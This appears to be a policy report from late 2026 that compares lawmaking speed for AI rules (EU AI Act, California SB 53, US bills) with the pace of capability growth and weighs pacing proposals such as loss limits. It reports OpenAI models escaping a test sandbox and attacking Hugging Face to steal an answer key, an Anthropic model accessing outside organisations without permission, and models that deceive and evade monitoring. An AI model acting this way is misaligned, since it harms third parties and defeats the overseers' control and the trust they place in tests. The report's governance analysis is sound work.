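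If half of OSHA's 93 months went on analysis, drafting and reading comments, and AI made that work five times as fast, a standard would take about 56 months, or 14 doublings of AI capability instead of 23. AI could do little to shorten the other half if it consisted of site visits, hearings, approvals and changes of leadership. Companies and campaigners can also use AI, so agencies may have to answer far more comments and legal challenges.

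## Case histories: rules on AI set against the pace of AI

Lawmakers began writing rules for AI itself only around 2021. The European Union and California now have laws in force on the most capable models. The US Congress had passed no such law by July 2026, when two AI models broke out of a test and attacked another company, and it still hadn't by early December.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. General-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, did not fit this scheme.

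EU governments noticed that the draft AI Act had a gap on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT made it obvious. Their joint position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, covered these systems but left the Commission to write the requirements later. Parliament wanted the requirements in the law itself and added them in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

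Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
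| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for general-purpose models | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and national governments agree on a text | 32 |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | 38 |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
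| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The EU's AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, almost twice the average for EU laws. But legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose models just a year after ChatGPT's release, because they could add them to a bill already in progress. Those rules could not be enforced for another 32 months, so almost three quarters of the time between ChatGPT's release and enforcement came after the main political argument was over.

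Some of that wait was useful, since companies had to prepare and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, had to hire staff. In the final year, the duties applied but the Office could not yet penalize violations. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. When the Office gained its enforcement powers, the unit using them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

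The rules for high-risk uses have been delayed further. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but key standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The EU separated this amendment from a larger package and fast-tracked it to beat the August 2026 deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and national governments gave their final approval by the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

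EU institutions can evidently move fast when a fixed deadline forces them to. The amendment took eight months, about a fifth as long as the original Act. It was also much easier to agree on, because it mostly gave companies more time. Had it taken the average 20 months, the high-risk rules would have applied for almost a year before being postponed.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive, and a later start date leaves most of them in place.

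The postponement has limited relevance to a takeoff because it mostly concerns uses such as hiring, education and public services, where the harm grows as organisations adopt AI. The dates are unchanged for the duties on developers of the most powerful models. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, which can now supervise certain AI systems that these developers build on their own models.

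In December 2026, the duties for general-purpose models and the first eight bans are in force, and the main high-risk rules are still a year away. A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Those models will be at least two years old by then and, if capability doubles every four months, six doublings behind the best new ones, so the extra time probably reduces safety only slightly.

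### California's SB 53

California needed two attempts to pass a law on very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in late August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their work for his next bill, SB 53.

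| Date | Step | Months since SB 1047's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | 0 |
| 29 August 2024 | The legislature passes it | 7 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | 8 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | 11 |
| 17 June 2025 | The expert group publishes its final report | 16 |
| 13 September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53 | 19 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it | 20 |
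| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 23 |

California's legislature took 29 weeks to pass SB 1047 and 36 weeks to pass SB 53, close to its usual 32 to 33. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 caused most of the delay, and he signed SB 53 exactly one year later. If AI capability was doubling every four months, it grew eightfold in that year.

Wiener gave up a good deal to get SB 53 signed, including a shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

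SB 53's lighter requirements help explain why it could take effect only three months after it was signed, whereas the EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year. The leading companies had already published their own safety frameworks, so the law largely turned an existing practice into a legal duty. A law that required new kinds of testing or a new inspectorate would need more time before it took effect.

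SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before release. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Three months is most of a doubling time at the latest rate, but a regulator would still learn of such a model much sooner from these summaries than from its release.

### The United States after the July incident

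In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, the models worked out that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had an answer key for the test. They broke out and attacked the platform to get it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but a leading company had visibly failed to control its models, so this is a reasonable date from which to measure how quickly the US government responds.

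| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since the incident | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | 0 | |
| 12 September | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress | 8 | None |
| September | The US and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | At most 11 | Diplomatic |
| 29 September | Trump and AI executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 11 | None |
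| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 13 | Binding, under existing law |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | 16 | |
| Early December | Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI | 20 | |

The case began with statements from industry leaders. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access, the first step of his three-step plan. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that other industry leaders had responded within two days. Elon Musk agreed publicly, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down.

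OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, less than two months after the incident. No legislature could have ordered a delay so soon, but because this one was voluntary, OpenAI could end it at any time.

The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it morally binding and says it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarises the terms as an instruction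 to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

Trump issued a binding executive order to federal agencies alongside the voluntary Accord. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order was meant to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" across the government. An executive order takes effect as fast as a voluntary promise, so the administration could have used one for safety rules too, at least for the AI that federal agencies buy and use.

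The Accord could still become the basis of a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. SB 53 shows that lawmakers can quickly turn companies' existing commitments into duties. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. But if companies keep their promises only loosely, a law that copies them will add little.

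The first binding federal action used powers that were not written for AI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that the FTC sent its demands for documents on safety incidents on 14 October. Companies must answer such demands or challenge them. The FTC has had authority over unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. It can investigate and punish them, but it cannot license a model or require tests before a company trains one.

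Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. By early December, members of the old Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Any not enacted before that Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the White House's own plan as a proposal that would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws. If Congress adopted that plan without adding a strong federal standard, the United States could lose SB 53 and end up with fewer binding rules.

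Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his essay, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A bill introduced on the new Congress's first day that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect at about the end of 2027, more than three months after the later date. If Congress passed a law that day but delayed its start by 18 months, it would take effect in July 2028. Amodei's dates are one executive's judgement, but either law would be late even if those dates were three months too early.

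### Lead times in doublings

The table converts these periods into doublings of METR's time horizon. METR's original doubling time of seven months roughly reflects the pace of AI progress while Europe was legislating. Its latest figure, 3.6 months, gives a rough projection for a government process of the same length starting now, if progress continues at its present rate.

| Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Growth | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth |
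|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 | 48-fold | 10.8 | 1,800-fold |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's effect | 23 | 3.3 | 10-fold | 6.4 | 84-fold |
| A start date 18 months after enactment | 18 | 2.6 | 6-fold | 5 | 32-fold |
| SB 53 alone, introduction to effect | 12 | 1.7 | 3-fold | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| EU postponement, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 1.1 | 2-fold | 2.2 | 5-fold |
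| July incident to White House Accord | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 0.7 | 1.6-fold |

The 18-month start date is a real option, because one draft bill in Congress would delay most of its measures by that long. At the latest rate, five doublings would occur between the president signing the law and those measures taking effect.

When the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose models in June 2023, the best-known model was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes by METR's measurements. By April 2026, four months before the AI Office could enforce those duties, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, or 240 times as long, for Claude Mythos Preview.

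A model's danger depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it, what it can connect to and how well other people's defences work, so it does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks the model can complete. Going from one-hour to 32-hour programming tasks might add little danger if the developer confines the model well, while a much smaller improvement could add more if it let the model escape from its test environment. The growth factors are more useful for estimating how much models may have changed, by the time a rule applies, from the ones legislators had in mind when they wrote it.

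At the latest rate, one doubling takes just under 16 weeks. Within that time after the July incident, every response in the United States was voluntary, diplomatic or an investigation under an existing law. Every new statute in these cases, including the EU's hurried postponement, took more than two doublings. If the danger level is only one doubling above the warning level, a government will have to rely on powers it already has.

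### Whether the rules went out of date

The July incident is the clearest evidence that AI outran the EU's rules. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI, and also Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The lawyer Barry Scannell told the outlet that the law "never envisaged" agents that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission disagrees. An official accepted that the Commission could not police tests as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

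Both positions are plausible. The exemption lets researchers experiment without meeting the requirements for finished products, and cancelling it after every accident would leave them unsure which rules applied. But the Act is also meant to control systemic risk, and a model that attacks European customers' systems can harm them even if no one has sold it. If the lawyers are right, an AI company's most capable models fall into a gap in the law for their first months.

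The EU AI Act's rules on incident reporting have a similar weakness. They require reports of "serious" incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the Act but that later incidents may fall outside the duty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

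California's definition is clearer but may be too narrow. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A near miss that regulators would want to know about could therefore go unreported.

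Numbers written into law can also become outdated. SB 53 covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, so it shares the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, and those models might fall below the threshold. California's technology department must advise each year on updating the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

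Other evidence suggests that broad duties can cover abilities their drafters never considered. Few legislators in 2023 were thinking of swarms of agents that hack another company to pass a test, but the AI Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gave the AI Office grounds to ask about them without an amendment. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

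By luck, the Office's powers also took effect on 2 August, less than three weeks after the incident. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, seven weeks before the FTC's demands. The law behind those powers took the longest to develop of any in these cases, but it supported one of the fastest binding responses because the EU had started work on it five years earlier.

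Those powers are broad. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and request access to the model, including its source code. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. None of these powers depends on a list of dangerous abilities that someone has to keep up to date.

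The Commission can change some of the Act's lists and numbers through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under authority from Parliament and national governments. It can adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations this way. Parliament and the governments normally have three months to object, so even this faster route takes most of one doubling time at the latest rate. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission a similar power over the categories of AI used to describe what each testing body can assess.

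But delegation also caused the Act's longest delay. Legislators left the technical detail of the high-risk rules to standards organisations, which did not finish in time, so all the high-risk requirements had to wait. Delegation saves time only if the body given the task can finish it quickly, or if the basic duty applies in the meantime. The duties for general-purpose models could apply in the meantime because developers could follow a voluntary code of practice or show in another way that they complied.

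Older laws have covered some of the new harms too. Besides the FTC's investigation, Bot Mutiny mentions a non-profit's lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law through its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Whatever the court decides, the plaintiffs could sue without waiting for an AI statute. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it offers little protection against irreparable harm.

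On balance, the broad duties have worked better than the detailed provisions as AI has gained new abilities. The main problem is the definitions that determine when a duty applies: whether a model is on the market, how much computing power went into it, and how much harm makes an incident serious. Legislators could base those definitions on what a model can do and which systems it can reach, including before release. They would then have less to amend when the next model behaved unexpectedly.

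A broad duty also needs enough people to apply it. The AI Office has to judge what each new model can do, and its enforcement unit began with 36 staff. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, the office was still gathering information because it had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny reports no finding by then that either company had broken the law.

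## Proposals to limit the speed of AI progress by rule

A government that cannot act faster could try to slow AI down. If six doublings separate the warning level from the danger level, and each takes four months, a rule that takes three years to make will arrive a year late. It would arrive in time only if each doubling took more than six months, so AI would have to progress at less than two thirds of its present speed.

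In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. That autumn, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI made more specific proposals, and members of Congress drafted bills.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down enough to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe. He did not ask them to stop training models. After embedded evaluators, his plan calls for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step is for democratic governments to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

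He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study this behaviour. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, outlines a federal law with five principles. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks. The other two principles, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and "pacing the frontier", would most directly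 affect how long governments have to respond.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" law that would make a company wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait.

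At the present pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference. If a new generation of models takes four months, the wait adds at most 12%, and probably less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. A wait would matter much more if AI began to improve itself in weeks. The table applies the wait to the accelerating path from the growth models, in which the first doubling takes six months and each later one is a fifth shorter than the one before. If every doubling needs a new model built with the help of the last, the wait sets a minimum time per doubling, just as training time can.

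| Waiting period | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 30 |
| 14 days | 27 | 32 |
| 60 days | 30 | 50 |
| 90 days | 35 | 65 |

A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore do little for a legislature that is already late, but it could prevent the final part of an accelerating takeoff from happening within a few months. It might also make progress less smooth, because a company that faces the same wait after a small improvement as after a large one has a reason to save up its improvements for one much better model.

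Pacing the frontier would instead mean setting capability thresholds in law. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. The delay would last as long as the safety work took. If that was two years, the response window would be two years longer, however short the doubling time had become.

Anthropic has also taken two similar steps itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, and postponed pretraining of its next generation from November to January. Six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out. But it gives a legislature extra time equal to only about a third of one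 doubling, and only once.

Both principles depend on a measure of capability, because somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last or has reached a threshold.

### What pretraining loss measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes a measure that AI companies already use in their research. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems, write code and behave as they want.

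Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts after the first stage. Researchers give it text that they kept out of its training. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. Over *n* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model would have a loss of 1.39 if it always gave the right token a 25% chance, and 0.69 if it always gave it a 50% chance. Pachocki calls this quantity log-perplexity. The table shows the levels he reports on OpenAI's test data and the typical probability each implies, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

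| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Such small gains in prediction can bring large gains in ability because some tokens are much harder to predict than others. Almost any model can complete a common phrase, but to predict the result of a calculation or the next step of a proof, a model needs something like the ability to work it out. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the other methods as mostly ways to harness it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

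Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to pass the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Like Amodei's pacing principle, this proposal ties progress to safety work rather than to fixed dates.

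A loss limit could apply to abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki doesn't know what a model with a loss of 0.68 will be able to do, and a limit at 0.70 would not require anyone to know. The limit might have to be set soon. Loss would take 33 months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2022 to early 2026, but less than five months at the rate since then.

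### What a limit on loss would miss

Researchers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect anything a model gains during that stage. Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

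GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses, although o3 scores 22 points higher, or almost a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Tracking loss would also have been a poor way to detect the acceleration that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, since OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until almost two years later.

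Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models. If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a strict limit would stretch a four-month doubling time to almost eight months, and six doublings would take 46 months instead of 24. The three-year rule would then be in time, but at the upper end of Ivanov's interval, six doublings would take only 32 months and the rule would be late.

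Even the upper end may be too hopeful, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to such a case. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, raises the concern that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, so a limit could push companies towards the riskier kind of training.

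Companies could also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training data or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because the company might have good technical reasons. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

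Even if two companies report their models' losses honestly, the figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second would breach a limit that bars averages below 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

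### How a limit can store up a jump

A company that obeys a loss limit can keep looking for better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the limit ends, or one company breaks it, capability could quickly rise to nearly what it would have been without the limit. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them immediately.

Suppose a limit holds AI capability flat for a year in which it would have doubled three times, but half of that progress accumulates in methods that go unused until the limit ends. Capability then rises at once by one and a half doublings, or almost threefold, so the limit has turned a smooth rise into a pause followed by a jump. A government still benefits if it uses the year to finish its rules, but it is worse off if it takes the pause as a sign that the danger has passed.

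Most ways of slowing AI can create this overhang. If companies move computers from capability research to safety research, they can move them back. If they delay a release, they may have a better model ready by the time the delay ends. Larsen and colleagues would limit research on better pretraining methods as well as training runs. This would reduce the overhang but require much closer supervision. Regulators could also lift a limit in small steps. Larsen and colleagues think Pachocki's proposal would be good even without these additions, because the overhang may never be released suddenly and a weak standard can be improved.

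### Other measures a law could use

Each candidate measure is visible to different people at a different time.

| Measure | Who can observe it | When | What a limit on it would restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and the owner of the computers | Before training, from the plans | Jumps that come from much larger training runs; calendar speed only in part |
| Pretraining loss | The developer, or an auditor with access to the model | During and after pretraining | Jumps and calendar speed in pretraining; neither in reinforcement learning |
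| Capability index | The developer first; anyone after release | After most of the training | Both, but often only by restricting a model that already exists |
| Tests of named abilities | The developer and evaluators with access | During training at the earliest, usually after it | Passage beyond a dangerous level; neither jumps nor speed below it |
| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer, or evaluators inside the company | Continuously, from internal records | Calendar speed, by weakening the feedback loop; not jumps from human ideas |

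Training compute gives the earliest notice, which helps explain why lawmakers in Europe and California chose it. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on training compute assume that AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. He also cited signs that pretraining was reaching its limits, which OpenAI's recent training losses contradict. His concern about relying on compute has held up better. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. A law that relied on that threshold alone would miss some of the most capable models.

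If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, a developer could get nine times as much from the same 10^26 operations after two years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute as a measure because such efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration.

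A capability index comes closest to measuring the speed of AI progress directly, and a law could in principle limit how many points a company's models gain each year. The limit would cover gains from reinforcement learning. However, the scores are imprecise for legal purposes. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between that model and GPT-5, so a company close to the limit could plausibly argue that it had complied. Companies could also lower their scores by avoiding benchmarks on which their models did well.

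Tests of specific abilities are more informative about danger than an index is. A regulator can more easily explain stopping a model because it can break into a power grid than because it scored 165. But tests cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. Pachocki also expects models at the next level of loss to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, and current auditing methods to work less well. The tests may therefore become less reliable as models approach the danger level.

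The share of research done by AI is the most direct measure of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of its own figures and expects them to change if companies coordinate on pacing. A legal limit on this share would need a definition that companies couldn't easily meet in form only. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code while people choose most of the research directions, so the share would be high if the law counted coding and low if it counted choosing directions. A company could also keep a person nominally in charge who approved whatever the AI proposed.

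Kaplan proposes tracking a combination of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI. Combining measures seems the better approach, since each covers something the others miss. A regulator could use compute to choose which training runs to watch, loss to estimate the model's strength midway through a run, and tests to decide what the company may do with the model. But a rule with several measures takes longer to write and gives companies more to dispute.

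### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause third parties through unintended actions.

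The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine objects that existing AI already has such traits. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

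| Proposal | Limit on speed | Approval or blocking | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None | Government can block dangerous models | After enactment |
| MONITOR Act | None directly | Approval before an advanced model's release | After enactment |
| SAFE AI Act | Government can limit the growth of capabilities | Government can block dangerous models | Mostly 18 months after enactment |
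| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause | Outright ban on superintelligence and its listed precursors | After enactment |
| Amodei's outline | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Thresholds for training and deployment | No bill yet |

Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, gives a government a definite point at which it can block a model. But alone, this does not slow the development of models a company uses only internally. The company could keep using an unapproved model to build the next one, so the gap between internal and released models might grow.

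The SAFE AI Act's growth limits are its most relevant power for a fast takeoff, but they would take effect late. If the new Congress took nine months to enact the bill, about as long as California took to enact SB 53, and the growth limits were among the measures delayed by 18 months, they could not begin until about April 2029. That is seven doublings after December 2026, at four months per doubling. A simple waiting period could start much sooner, because Anthropic's example shows that a company needs little preparation to leave a model unused for two weeks.

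The bills also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that the White House may be unreceptive even if the new Democratic majorities pass a bill.

### Whether companies should set the pace

Critics can reasonably ask why the companies racing to build AI should decide how fast it progresses. These companies have investors to satisfy and know more than anyone who might check them. Anthropic chose a waiting period at most a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends for everyone, and Parekh notes that the company describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company can also propose rules that are easier for it to follow than for its competitors.

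According to Stanton, Amodei himself warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His outline would give governments or licensed testers the power to block models. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they have complied with the rules. The stronger case for voluntary limits is that they can start now and be useful in the months before a law takes effect, as long as legislators don't treat them as a reason to wait.

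### Antitrust law

Competition law normally bars rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

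The antitrust objection applies most strongly to limits that companies agree on among themselves. It applies less to a pause that one company adopts alone, and a limit set by statute should avoid most of the difficulty, since a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could come much sooner than a statute and might be enough to let companies share measurements, though perhaps not to let them agree on a date before which nobody trains a larger model.

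### Competition with China

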